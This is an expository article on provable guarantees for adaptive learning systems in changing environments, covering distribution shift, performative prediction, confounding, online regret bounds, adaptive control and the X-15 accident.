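# Adaptive learning systems and the guarantees that can be proved for them in changing environments

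## What adaptation is and what a guarantee promises

An adaptive learning system is a program or machine that changes its predictions or actions as the data it receives change. Examples include a spam filter that updates whenever its user marks a message as junk, an engine that picks advertisements for a search page, and an autopilot that retunes itself as an aircraft gains speed. Engineers have built such systems since about 1960, and early failures are part of why they now prove theorems about them. Gibson and Acharya (2025), in *Regret Analysis*, recall that an experimental X-15 aircraft crashed in 1967 while flying with an "adaptive" controller tuned by rules of thumb. Several decades of work on provably robust controllers followed.

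In this literature, a guarantee is a theorem that a system will achieve at least a stated level of performance if its environment meets certain conditions. Researchers in online learning, control theory, statistics, causal inference and other fields prove such theorems, but they assume different conditions and measure performance differently, so two systems that both "provably adapt" may have little in common.

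### The learner and its environment

The learner is the system that adapts, and the environment is whatever produces the learner's data and responds to its actions. *Learning under Distributional Drift* (Zaichyk, 2025) describes the loop between them with the equation θₜ₊₁ = F(θₜ, uₜ, ηₜ). The environment's state θₜ determines the probability distribution of the data at time t, uₜ is the learner's action, and ηₜ stands for all outside influences. In each round, the learner receives data from the current distribution, updates itself and acts, and the environment moves to its next state.

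If uₜ does not affect F, the learner only predicts. A weather forecaster, for example, does not affect the rain and can later work out how any other forecast would have scored. A learner that acts has neither advantage. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, describe the advertising engine of the Bing search site, where the scores of a statistical model help decide which ads appear. Those choices affect clicks, users' willingness to come back, advertisers' later bids and the data used to train the next model. The engine's data also do not show what users would have done with the ads it left out.

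A learner's predictions can change the outcomes it predicts, depending on how people use them. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) describe a bank that uses an ordinary classifier to predict which customers will default. The bank may charge higher interest rates to customers with a high predicted risk, which makes them more likely to default. Other customers change their payment patterns to improve their scores.

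### Kinds of change

Distribution shift is any change in the probability distribution that the data come from. The simplest case is a single shift between training and use. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a spam filter that learned from an office mailbox and now has to sort personal mail. The office mail is the source distribution and the personal mail is the target distribution. The distribution can also change while the learner runs, either by gradual drift, as when the wording of spam evolves over years, or by an abrupt switch, as when an accident blocks a main road. Many theorems assume a variation budget, an upper limit on the total change over the period. A hundred steps of size 0.01 use up the same budget as one jump of size 1, though the jump makes all the learner's old data misleading at once.

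Some shifts come from the learner itself. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call a prediction performative when it causally influences what it predicts. If a site predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, a click becomes more likely, so the prediction is self-fulfilling. A traffic service that forecasts an empty road sends drivers there, which makes the forecast wrong. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe these effects with a distribution map, a function that assigns to each model the distribution that results from deploying it.

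Each retraining then changes the data that the next one has to fit. Suppose a service publishes a forecast f of how full a road will be, as a fraction of its capacity, and the road then fills to 0.9 − 0.5f. A forecast of 0.9 produces 0.45. The service retrains and forecasts 0.45, which produces 0.675, and forecasting that produces 0.5625. The forecasts approach 0.6, the only forecast that is still correct after publication, and their distance from it halves each time. If drivers reacted more than one for one, each retraining would overshoot by more than the last. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present the general theorem, due to Perdomo and colleagues. Let γ measure how strongly the loss curves in the model's parameters, β how fast its gradient changes with the data, and ε how far the distribution moves per unit of change in the model. Retraining converges whenever ε < γ/β. The model it reaches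 is "performatively stable", which means it is the best model for the data it produces. A different model might still have a lower loss on the data that it would produce.

Shifts can also be sorted by which part of the distribution changes. Let x be the input and y the label the learner has to predict. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes while p(y | x), the chance of each label given the input, stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. In label shift, p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays the same, as when an epidemic raises the share of patients with flu but doesn't change the symptoms of flu. In concept shift, p(y | x) changes while p(x) stays the same, as when a user decides that newsletters are junk. A learner without fresh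 labels can't detect concept shift, because the distribution of inputs doesn't change.

*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) calls the distinction between covariate shift and label shift subtle, and confusing the two can lead to serious errors. Suppose 90% of flu patients and 10% of other patients have a fever. When one patient in ten has flu, half of the patients with a fever have flu. When half of all patients have flu, that share rises to 90%. The illness has not changed, but a learner that assumed covariate shift would still give a patient with a fever a 50% chance of having flu.

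### Observation and intervention in a clinic

Observation means data recorded without the learner setting any variable. Intervention means setting a variable from outside or changing the mechanism that produces it; do(X = x) denotes fixing X at x. Observational and interventional data can lead to opposite decisions.

A hypothetical clinic has 1,000 patients, half severely ill and half mildly ill. Treatment A cures 50% of severe patients and 90% of mild ones, while treatment B cures 40% and 80%, so A is better for both groups. The doctors give A to 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones, and B to the rest.

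| | Severe, cured | Mild, cured | All patients on it, cured | If everyone got it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 200 of 400 | 90 of 100 | 290 of 500 (58%) | 70% |
| Treatment B | 40 of 100 | 320 of 400 | 360 of 500 (72%) | 60% |

The 58% is P(cured | A), the cure rate among patients who got A. It weights the two severity groups by their shares among those patients (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90%). The 70% is P(cured | do(A)), which weights the groups by their shares in the whole clinic (0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90%). Severity is a confounder, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. It makes A look worse than it is because A goes mostly to patients who were likely to do badly anyway.

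Which number a learner needs depends on its job. For predicting how a patient on A will fare, 58% is right, provided the learner knows nothing else about the patient and the doctors keep their habits. It is misleading for choosing treatments, because a learner that went by the raw records would put everyone on B, and the clinic's overall cure rate would fall from 65% to 60%. The harm here comes from acting on the prediction, and *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) likewise treats deploying a predictive model as an intervention.

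The same reversal appears in real records of kidney stone treatment. Bonovas and Piovani (2023), in *Simpson’s Paradox in Clinical Research*, report the success rates of open surgery and a less invasive procedure. Surgery did better on small stones (93.1% against 86.7%) and on large ones (73.0% against 68.8%), but worse overall (78.0% against 82.6%), because most patients with large stones had surgery. *Causal Confirmation Measures* reweights the two groups by their shares among all patients, as in the clinic above, and surgery comes out ahead. Calculated from the counts, the corrected rates are about 83% for surgery and 78% for the alternative. Intensive care is especially prone to this problem because doctors there often choose treatments by how ill the patient is. *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care* uses the standard name, confounding by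 indication.

Reweighting works only if somebody recorded the confounder. Bottou and colleagues argue that the real problem is the confounders nobody knows about, and that random assignment deals with those as well. If a coin decides who gets A, about half of each treatment group will be severe cases, and the recorded rates will be roughly 70% and 60% without any correction. But they report that in ad placement an experiment typically takes a couple of months, and that randomising over users and advertisers at once is probably impossible.

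### The four parts of a guarantee

A guarantee specifies which changes are allowed, what information the learner gets, what standard the learner is measured against, and in what sense the guarantee holds.

The allowed changes range from a small shift in one distribution to anything an adversary might choose. For example, *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) allows interventions on the process that generates the data but excludes changes to the learner's objective. The information available to the learner matters as much as the changes allowed. A learner may see labelled examples from the target distribution or only inputs, and after each round it may learn the loss of every option or only the loss of the one it took. A learner that is allowed to randomise its actions can also learn facts that one that only observes cannot.

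A standard of comparison is necessary because no learner can promise low error in an environment that is mostly noise. The usual standard is regret, the learner's loss minus the loss of some stated comparator. Over T rounds Gibson and Acharya define it as

Reg(T) = Σₜ ℓₜ(θ̂ₜ) − min_θ Σₜ ℓₜ(θ),

where ℓₜ(θ) is the loss of choice θ in round t and θ̂ₜ is what the learner chose. This is static regret, since the comparator is the best single choice in hindsight. Dynamic regret uses a sequence of choices that may change over time. The difference is large when the environment moves. Say A is the right answer for 50 days and B for the next 50. A learner that answers A throughout makes 50 mistakes, and so does the best fixed choice, so its static regret is zero. Its dynamic regret against the sequence "A, then B" is 50. For a single decision, regret is just the shortfall from the best option: 10 percentage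 points for the learner that puts the whole clinic on B.

Control engineers instead ask for stability, which means the system's signals stay bounded or return to a desired state after a disturbance. They usually also ask that the error relative to a reference system shrink towards zero. Gibson and Acharya explain why boundedness needs a proof in control and seldom gets one in online learning. In online regression, the inputs don't depend on the learner's earlier estimates, so it is reasonable to assume they are bounded. In adaptive control, the inputs do depend on earlier estimates, so a bad estimate can drive the next input out of range.

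The last part, the sense in which the promise holds, is the easiest to overlook. A regret of √T over 10,000 rounds is 100 units of excess loss, or 0.01 per round on average. If the loss in a round can be at most 1, a system can meet this bound and still fail completely for 100 rounds in a row, which a promise about every step would rule out. Statistical theorems typically hold with high probability. In the form that Redko and colleagues give, the gap between measured and true error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training sample. With δ = 0.05, the gap may exceed ε for up to one sample in twenty, and the user cannot tell from the theorem whether theirs is such a sample. Stability claims can also be probabilistic. In *Learning to Test*, Zheng, Deng and colleagues (2026) call a system such as a power grid stable if its trajectory stays within a set limit with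 at least a set probability under the current operating conditions. They note that this does not mean that individual trajectories settle down.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Suppose the clinic has only treated adults and now admits children. In one possible world, A cures 80% of children and B cures 40%; in another, the figures are reversed. The adult records are identical in both. Before it treats any children, a learner that gives A with probability q falls short of the best treatment by 40(1 − q) percentage points in the first world and by 40q in the second, so it loses at least 20 points in one of them. Neither more adult records nor a better algorithm can guarantee a smaller loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) makes the same point about distribution shift in general, that two targets can agree on all the source data and need opposite answers.

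The problem can arise without any new kind of patient. Suppose the clinic's files list treatments and outcomes but omit severity. The files are consistent with the clinic described above, where A is better, but they are equally consistent with a clinic where all patients are alike and A cures 58% of them while B cures 72%, so B is better. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs such pairs of models, which match on all observational data but differ under intervention, and the causal hierarchy theorem shows how common these pairs are.

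The learner needs something besides the old data to tell such worlds apart, and six fields supply it in different ways. In online learning, the losses can change in any way within fixed bounds, the learner sees its loss after each choice, and the guarantee limits its total regret. In control theory, the system has a known form but unknown parameters, the controller measures the system as it runs, and the guarantee is that the signals stay bounded while the error against a chosen reference shrinks. In the statistical view, the learner has labelled source data, and often unlabelled target data, and the guarantee bounds the target error with high probability by the source error plus a measure of the shift. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) aims for a bound of this kind. The certification view puts few limits on the shift and lets the learner inspect unlabelled target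 data. It can promise low error with high probability on the cases the learner answers because the learner may abstain, that is, decline to predict or act. The causal view describes change as intervention on a causal model (a graph of causes with a probability rule for each variable given its direct causes) and compares the learner's expected result with that of the best decision after the intervention. In the Bayesian view, each environment the learner might be in has a prior probability, the learner revises these probabilities as data arrive, and the guarantee is the best performance on average over the prior.

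## The online learning view: do as well as the best choice in hindsight

Online learning makes weaker assumptions about change than the other five views. The losses need not come from a probability distribution, and next month need not resemble this one. An adversary who knows the learner's algorithm may choose every loss. A guarantee is still possible because it limits only the gap between the learner's total loss over many rounds and that of a comparator facing the same losses. Using the total also allows for early losses while the learner is still finding out about its environment.

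Gibson and Acharya trace the idea to David Blackwell and James Hannan, who in the 1950s studied a player in a repeated game against an unpredictable opponent. The player's losses could grow without limit whatever it did, so they were compared with those of the best single strategy in hindsight. In 2003 Martin Zinkevich formulated the problem as online convex optimisation, the form that most researchers now use. In each round the learner picks a point θ̂ₜ from a convex set (one that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points). It then sees the entire loss function ℓₜ and incurs the loss ℓₜ(θ̂ₜ). Researchers call this full feedback, unlike the harder case where the learner sees only the loss of its own choice. Each loss function must be convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never runs below the graph.

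*Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (Hazan, 2019) adds two restrictions. First, the losses must have a fixed scale, or an adversary could keep shrinking them and the learner would never make up for its first loss. Second, the set of choices must have limits or structure. With infinitely many unrelated options, an adversary could put a high loss on whatever the learner picks and leave some other option at zero.

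Under these conditions, even a fixed comparator can be a high standard. In Hazan's example, one share doubles on even days and halves on odd days, while another does the reverse. Holding either share gains nothing in the long run, but an investor who resets the portfolio to equal halves every day gains 25% a day. This equal split counts as one fixed portfolio, so a learner whose regret in log wealth grows more slowly than the number of days reaches the same long-run growth rate, without any statistical assumption about the market.

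### Online gradient descent and its bound

The basic algorithm moves the learner's choice a small step downhill on the loss function it has just seen:

θ̂ₜ₊₁ = Π(θ̂ₜ − ηₜgₜ).

Here gₜ is the gradient of ℓₜ at θ̂ₜ, ηₜ is the step size, and Π returns the nearest allowed point if the step has left the set. Let D be the diameter of the set and G an upper limit on the length of any gradient. Hazan's proof compares the learner with an arbitrary fixed point u. A convex function never lies below its tangent, so

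ℓₜ(θ̂ₜ) − ℓₜ(u) ≤ gₜ·(θ̂ₜ − u).

Next, consider how the update changes the learner's distance from u. Returning to the set cannot take the learner further from a point inside it, so

‖θ̂ₜ₊₁ − u‖² ≤ ‖θ̂ₜ − u‖² − 2ηₜgₜ·(θ̂ₜ − u) + ηₜ²G².

Solving for the middle term gives

2gₜ·(θ̂ₜ − u) ≤ (‖θ̂ₜ − u‖² − ‖θ̂ₜ₊₁ − u‖²)/ηₜ + ηₜG².

If the learner's loss in some round is much higher than u's, its next step brings it closer to u, apart from a small error that depends on the step size, but it cannot keep getting closer forever.

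Now add up all T rounds with ηₜ = D/(G√t). The distance terms mostly cancel between neighbouring rounds and leave at most D²/η_T, which equals GD√T. The error terms add up to GD(1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√T), which is at most 2GD√T. The total bounds twice the regret, so

Reg(T) ≤ (3/2)GD√T.

Suppose a learner forecasts each hour the probability θ that a road will be blocked. Let c be 1 if the road is blocked and 0 if it is clear, and let the loss be (θ − c)². Then D = 1 and G = 2, and the bound is 3√T. Over 10,000 hours the learner loses at most 300 more than the best constant forecast, or 0.03 an hour. Over 100 hours the bound is 0.3 an hour, which is useless because a constant forecast of 0.5 always loses 0.25 an hour.

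No algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T for convex losses in general. Hazan proves a lower bound of order GD√T that holds even when the losses come from one fixed distribution. In the simplest case, the learner picks θ between −1 and 1, and a fair coin toss determines whether the loss is θ or −θ. Every learner's expected loss is zero. The best fixed choice in hindsight takes advantage of whichever side came up more often, so its total loss over 10,000 tosses averages about −80, which makes the learner's expected regret about 80. The upper bound for this game is 300, so a better algorithm could improve the constant but not the rate.

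Regret can be far smaller when the losses curve upwards everywhere. If they curve at least as strongly as the parabola αθ²/2, gradient descent with step size 1/(αt) has regret of at most G²(1 + ln T)/(2α). For the road forecast, α is 2, and the bound for 10,000 hours falls from 300 to about 10. With these steps, the learner's forecast is the average of all past outcomes.

### How a fixed comparator fails

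Suppose the road is clear for 5,000 hours, and then a landslide blocks it for the next 5,000. The best constant forecast is 0.5, which has a loss of 0.25 every hour and 2,500 in total. A comparator that moves from 0 to 1 at the landslide has no loss. The averaging learner's total loss is also about 2,500, so its static regret is almost zero, well within its guarantee. Yet after 5,000 hours of a blocked road, it still forecasts a blockage with a probability of about one half.

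The table gives the excess loss of three versions of gradient descent, all starting from a forecast of 0. In the right-hand column, a fair coin decides each hour whether the road is blocked, so the ideal forecast is always 0.5.

| Learner | One landslide: excess over the moving comparator | Coin tosses: expected excess over always 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all past outcomes | 2,500 | 3 |
| Steps that shrink as 1/√t | 36 | 26 |
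| Constant step of 0.05 | 5 | 130 |

Static regret bounds are the wrong way to rank these learners if you expect an abrupt change such as a landslide. The averaging learner has by far the best static bound but performs by far the worst after the change. Larger steps reduce the influence of old data faster but also make a learner more sensitive to noise, so the right step size depends on how much the environment will change.

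### Switching between experts

The first fixes came from prediction with expert advice, where the learner chooses among N options, such as rival weather models. The standard algorithm gives each expert a weight, multiplies it by e^(−α × loss) after every round, and follows the experts in proportion to their weights. For losses between 0 and 1, *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments* (Zhang, Lu and Zhou, 2018) gives an analysis that bounds the regret over T rounds by (ln N)/α + αT/8. The best α reduces this bound to √((T ln N)/2), which is about 59 for two experts and 10,000 rounds.

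This algorithm has the same weakness as the averaging learner. If expert A is right for 5,000 rounds and expert B is right from then on, B has e^(−5000α) times A's weight at the switch and needs 5,000 rounds to catch up. In 1998 Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth published a remedy called fixed share. After each update, the algorithm takes a small fraction of every expert's weight and divides the total equally among all of them. With α = 0.5 and a fraction of 1%, B's share of the weight never falls below about 1.3%, and B overtakes A eight rounds after the switch. *Parameter-Free Dynamic Regret for Unconstrained Linear Bandits* (2026) dates the study of dynamic regret from this work.

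There are 20,000 ways to follow two experts over 10,000 rounds with at most one switch. A learner could treat each of these schedules as an expert, and its regret against the best schedule would be at most √(5,000 × ln 20,000), or about 220. Fixed share comes close to this bound with two weights instead of 20,000, provided its user sets the fraction of weight it shares to suit the number of switches.

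### Regret on every interval

In 2007, Elad Hazan and C. Seshadhri proposed a different standard called adaptive regret, which is the learner's largest static regret over any interval of consecutive rounds. Good results at other times therefore can't offset poor results within an interval. Their bound for convex losses is of order √(T log³T), where T is the number of rounds in the whole period rather than in the interval. Even without the logarithms, the bound would be 100 for 10,000 rounds. It therefore gives no useful guarantee for intervals of 100 rounds or fewer, because no learner could lose more than 100 in them.

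*Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Daniely, Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz, 2015) closed this gap by turning any algorithm with regret R(T) into a learner whose regret on every interval of length τ is close to R(τ). *Minimizing Dynamic Regret and Adaptive Regret Simultaneously* (2020) describes a version that runs several copies of gradient descent at once, with lifetimes of one round, two, four and so on, and weights them by their performance. Each copy has a step size suited to its lifetime, and when it expires, its successor starts from its last output. The learner needs about 14 copies for ten thousand rounds. After the landslide, a short-lived copy with large steps adjusts within a few rounds and receives most of the weight.

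### A comparator that moves

Bounds on dynamic regret depend on how much the comparator sequence u₁, …, u_T changes. The usual measure of this change is the path length P = Σₜ ‖uₜ − uₜ₋₁‖, the total distance the sequence travels. The landslide comparator has a path length of 1.

The proof for gradient descent needs only one change. The distance terms no longer cancel completely, because the distance between learner and comparator also changes when the comparator moves, and each move adds at most D‖uₜ − uₜ₋₁‖/η. With a constant step η, Zhang and colleagues obtain

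regret ≤ 7D²/(4η) + DP/η + ηTG²/2.

A step chosen for P = 0 performs badly when P is large. Suppose the ideal road forecast moves a total distance of P = 100 over T = 10,000 hours. The step chosen for P = 0 is about 0.009 and gives a regret bound of about 11,000, which is more than the learner could lose by being completely wrong every hour. The best step for P = 100 is about 0.07 and lowers the bound to 2,850. In general, the best step gives regret of order √(T(1 + P)), whereas a step that ignores P gives regret of order (1 + P)√T.

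Zhang and colleagues also prove that √(T(1 + P)) is the best possible rate. Their adversary divides the T rounds into P/D blocks and moves the comparator only between blocks. Each block is then a separate static problem with TD/P rounds, in which the adversary can force a regret of GD√(TD/P)/2. The total regret is (G/2)√(TDP), or 1,000 with the numbers above.

P is seldom known in advance. Ader, a method from Zhang and colleagues, does not need it. Ader runs several copies of gradient descent, each with twice the step size of the one before, and averages their outputs with exponential weights. Whatever P is, one copy has a step size within a factor of two of the best, and the weighting adds only a little to the regret. For the road forecast, Ader needs eight copies, with step sizes from 0.009 to 1.2. Its guarantee for P = 100 is about 4,400, compared with 2,850 for a learner given P at the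 start. A refined version computes one gradient per round and shares it among all the copies.

This guarantee holds for every comparator sequence at once, so it remains useful when the data are noisy. Suppose a coin toss decides each hour whether the road is blocked. The sequence that matches every toss has zero loss, but its path length is about 5,000, which makes the bound against it too large to be informative. The constant forecast 0.5 has path length 0, and Ader's bound against it is about 650. Many earlier papers used only the minimiser of each round's loss as the comparator, which Zhang and colleagues warn leads to overfitting. In the coin example, no learner can be expected to match that comparator, because every learner's expected loss is at least 0.25 per toss. *When Is Tracking Affordable?* (2026) shows more generally that regret can grow more slowly than T only if P grows more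 slowly than DT.

Predictable movement does not have to count towards P. If the learner has a model of how the best choice moves, such as the daily cycle of traffic, Ader can apply it after every gradient step. Its bound then depends only on how far the comparator departs from the model.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2026), in *On the Relation Between Interval Regret and Dynamic Regret*, prove that low regret on every interval does not automatically give the best dynamic regret. Many researchers had believed that it did. The paper constructs losses on a ball, and decisions whose regret on every interval of length τ is at most √τ, for which the dynamic regret is still of order P^(2/5)T^(3/5). The optimal order is √(TP). The gap arises because interval regret compares the learner with a fixed point on each interval. A proof that divides time into short intervals adds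 regret for starting again on each one, while a proof that uses long intervals ignores movement within them. The gap is small in practice. Ignoring constants, it is a factor of 2.5 for T = 10,000 and P = 1. For linear losses, it disappears on sets with flat faces and corners. On other sets, Wang, Zhao and Zhou recover the optimal rate, up to logarithms, by running an interval algorithm on a larger ball with modified losses.

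Curved losses again allow lower regret, of order T^(1/3)P^(2/3). Dheeraj Baby and Yu-Xiang Wang proved this in 2021 with a long argument, and Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a short one in *From Switching to Dynamic Regret*. They replace the moving comparator with one that stays fixed most of the time and jumps when it is about ε away from the original, which takes about P/ε jumps. Existing algorithms for switching comparators incur only logarithmic regret per jump. The replacement adds about Tε to the regret, and balancing Tε against P/ε gives √(TP), which is larger than the T^(1/3)P^(2/3) bound.

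The improvement comes from making the jumps random, so that the replacement equals the original comparator on average in every round. In one dimension, rounding the comparator to multiples of ε with a single random offset is enough. Errors proportional to ε then cancel in expectation, leaving an added loss of about Tε². For T = 10,000 and P = 10, the best ε rises from 0.03 to 0.1, and both the number of jumps and the added loss from the replacement fall from about 316 to 100. The random sequence is used only in the proof, so the learner never has to generate it.

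When a model has many parameters, a loss may curve in only a few directions at a time. Squared error in linear regression behaves this way, and it belongs to a class called exp-concave losses. The bound then also depends on the number of parameters, d. Baby and Wang's 2022 bound contains the factor d^(10/3), which is ten billion when d is 1,000. A 2025 method reduced the factor to d, or 1,000, but needs a very large amount of computation. Wang, Yang and colleagues reach d^(2/3), or 100, with an efficient algorithm. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Dimension-Optimal Dynamic Regret in Exp-Concave Online Learning*, claim d^(1/3), or 10, and a lower bound that matches it up to logarithmic factors when T is at least of order d².

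That last result is best treated as provisional. An automated research system built on GPT-5.6 Sol did nearly all the work, and Li and colleagues do not plan to submit the paper to a journal or conference. They have checked the mathematical claims themselves and promise to publish a machine-assisted audit of the proofs.

*Revisiting Smoothed Online Learning* (2026) penalizes the learner for moving its own choice as well as for its losses, as a company might pay to reconfigure its servers. With a small change, Ader keeps the √(T(1 + P)) bound with this added penalty.

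### What the bounds take for granted

Convexity is a substantial assumption. Suppose a learner has to answer yes or no, and the correct answer is yes whenever the input exceeds some unknown threshold. This problem is easy when the inputs come from a fixed distribution. But an adversary can keep presenting the midpoint of the interval where the threshold might still lie, and declare the learner's answer wrong each time without contradicting any earlier label. The learner then errs in every round, though one fixed threshold would have made no mistakes.

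Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, study an intermediate case in which some inputs come from a fixed distribution and an adversary inserts any number of others. The learner may abstain, and is not penalized for abstaining on inserted inputs. If the learner knows the distribution, then in 10,000 rounds of the threshold problem it makes at most 32 mistakes, and its expected number of needless abstentions is at most two. If it doesn't know the distribution and the adversary fixes the insertions in advance, the best possible balance over T rounds is on the order of √T mistakes and √T needless abstentions. One fixed rule generates all the labels, so these results cover shifts in the inputs but not changes in the rule itself (concept shift).

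Regret bounds are most often criticized for assuming limits on losses and gradients instead of proving them. In linear regression, a tenfold increase in the inputs and outcomes can increase the gradient a hundredfold, and with no limit on the inputs the bound guarantees nothing. Gibson and Acharya reply that past estimates do not affect the inputs. This holds for Hazan's spam filter, which represents an email as a list of zeros and ones, one for each word in the dictionary. The filter's earlier decisions cannot make those numbers larger, so a designer can check the limits beforehand. The learner doesn't need G in advance, since it can set its step size from past gradients and still have regret of order √T.

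If the environment reacts to the learner, the inequality still holds as long as the limits do, but it means less. For example, the traffic service's forecast f causes a road to fill to 0.9 − 0.5f. To calculate the service's regret against a constant forecast of 0.45, we score that constant forecast on the traffic that the service's own forecasts produced. Nobody observes the traffic that would have followed if the service had always published 0.45, and low regret guarantees nothing about it.

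## The control theory view: keep the system stable while it learns

Online learning assumes limits on inputs and gradients, but control engineers have to prove them, because the physical system they control, called the plant, can diverge. Take a plant whose state follows xₜ₊₁ = axₜ + uₜ, where uₜ is the control input and the controller does not know that a = 2. If the controller does nothing, the state doubles at every step, so a disturbance of size 1 grows to about a million in 20 steps. Most machines would break before good performance in later rounds could make up for that.

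Control theorists therefore aim first to keep signals bounded and second to keep the tracking error (the gap between the plant's output and the desired output) small. They can guarantee both because only the plant's parameters are unknown and no adversary chooses what happens next.

### Model reference adaptive control and the MIT rule

An aircraft responds differently to the same stick movement at different speeds and altitudes, so a controller with fixed gains (the multipliers that turn measured errors into corrections) may suit only a small part of its range. In model reference adaptive control, the designer specifies a reference model, such as an ideal aircraft's response to the stick. The controller then tunes its gains θ while it runs, so that the plant's output y follows the reference output yₘ. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*,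 give the rule that Whitaker and colleagues introduced in 1958, later called the MIT rule:

dθ/dt = −k e ∇e, where e = y − yₘ.

This is gradient descent on the squared error, with step size k. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) distinguishes such direct methods, which tune the controller itself, from indirect methods, which estimate a model of the plant and use it to compute the controller's gains.

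The MIT rule can make a plant unstable, especially when there is a lag between measuring the error and adjusting the gains. Suppose the command has constant size r and the error at each step reflects the gain from one step earlier. The difference between the gain and its ideal value, θ̃, then follows θ̃ₜ₊₁ = θ̃ₜ − kr²θ̃ₜ₋₁, which shrinks to zero only if kr² < 1. With k = 0.1, the gain converges for commands of size 3, but commands of size 4 produce oscillations that grow by 26% per step. A pilot who tested the rule only on gentle manoeuvres could therefore miss the instability.

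### What happened to the X-15

The most famous failure of early adaptive control involved a different rule of thumb. The X-15 rocket plane reached six times the speed of sound, and one of the three built had an adaptive controller called the MH-96. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), this controller raised its gain until the system began to oscillate on the verge of instability, then held the oscillation below a preset size. It gave a nearly constant response across the flight range, and its designers did not need accurate aerodynamic data. But the pilot's commands could reduce the gain at bad moments, and the gain sometimes rose past the critical value and caused growing oscillations.

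On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance degraded the controls of an X-15 during a climb. The aircraft drifted off its heading, was pointing 15 degrees to the right at its peak altitude of 266,000 feet, and entered a spin at Mach 5. The pilot, Michael Adams, recovered from the spin into an upside-down dive. The MH-96 adaptive controller then began to oscillate, which prevented him from recovering from the dive, and the aircraft broke up at about 65,000 feet. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only accident to have killed the crew of an aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control.

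In *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) blame both the controller and failures of electrical power and instruments, which affected the pilot's decisions. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2008) reproduced much of the accident in simulation by assuming that the control surface on one side lost 80% of its effect. A modern adaptive controller recovered from the same simulated failure and completed the manoeuvre. Their claim that it would have flown all of the programme's roughly 200 flights safely goes well beyond that test.

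Researchers were already looking for rules with stability proofs before the crash. Annaswamy and Fradkov cite papers on this from 1963, 1965 and 1966. Dydek and colleagues describe how the field then turned from improving performance to proving stability after the crash.

### A proof that the error vanishes

These proofs use a Lyapunov function, a non-negative quantity that is zero only at the desired state and never increases as the system runs. The energy of a pendulum with friction is an example. For a learner, the function can be the squared distance between the estimated and true parameters.

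Gibson and Acharya show this for online regression, following a 1980 proof by Goodwin, Ramadge and Caines. The true output is yₜ = θ*·xₜ for a fixed unknown θ*, the learner predicts θ̂ₜ·xₜ, and its error is eₜ = θ̃ₜ·xₜ with θ̃ₜ = θ̂ₜ − θ*. It updates by

θ̂ₜ₊₁ = θ̂ₜ − αeₜxₜ/(m + ‖xₜ‖²), with 0 < α < 2 and m > 0.

Dividing by the squared size of the input normalises the step, so large inputs cannot cause the overshoot that makes the MIT rule diverge. Let Vₜ = ‖θ̃ₜ‖². Expanding the square gives

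Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ = −2αeₜ²/(m + ‖xₜ‖²) + α²eₜ²‖xₜ‖²/(m + ‖xₜ‖²)² ≤ −α(2 − α)eₜ²/(m + ‖xₜ‖²).

V therefore never increases, and the estimates stay bounded. Since V cannot fall below zero, all its decreases together are at most V₁. If no input is longer than X, it follows that

Σₜ eₜ² ≤ (m + X²)V₁/(α(2 − α)).

The total squared error stays below a fixed number however long the system runs, so eₜ must tend to zero. For α = m = 1, X² = 2 and V₁ = 4, the total is at most 12. Regret for convex losses can grow with √T, but this bound stays constant because one unchanging, noise-free rule generates every output. The theorem does not limit how late large errors can occur. In this example, up to 1,200 rounds could have an error above 0.1, at any point in the run.

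In a control loop, an engineer can't assume the limit X, but the inequality for V holds without it, so eₜ²/(m + ‖xₜ‖²) still tends to zero. Suppose the inputs can grow only in proportion to the largest error so far, as happens when the commands are bounded and a bounded output always implies a bounded control input. If the inputs grew without limit, the errors would have to grow with them, and the ratio would repeatedly return to some fixed positive level. This contradicts the ratio tending to zero, so the inputs stay bounded and the error tends to zero.

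### Correct predictions from wrong parameters

The proof shows that eₜ tends to zero, but θ̃ₜ need not. Suppose the true parameters are (2, 0), the learner starts at (0, 0), and the input is (1, 1) for the first thousand rounds. The correct output is 2 in each of these rounds. With α = m = 1, the error shrinks by two thirds per round and the estimate approaches (1, 1), which also gives 2. V falls from 4 and levels off at 2. If the input then changes to (1, −1), the correct output is still 2 but the learner predicts 0, so its error is as large as it was in the first round.

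The learner needs inputs that reveal every parameter. Gibson and Acharya call the inputs persistently exciting if some window length T and some β > 0 satisfy

Σ xτxτᵀ ⪰ βI, summed over τ from t to t + T, for every t.

This means that for every unit vector v, the sum of (v·xτ)² over every such window is at least β. Constant inputs of (1, 1) fail because they contribute nothing in the direction (1, −1). Inputs that alternate between (1, 1) and (1, −1) satisfy the condition with β = 2, and the estimate then converges to (2, 0). Persistent excitation is necessary and sufficient for the parameter error to shrink exponentially from any starting point.

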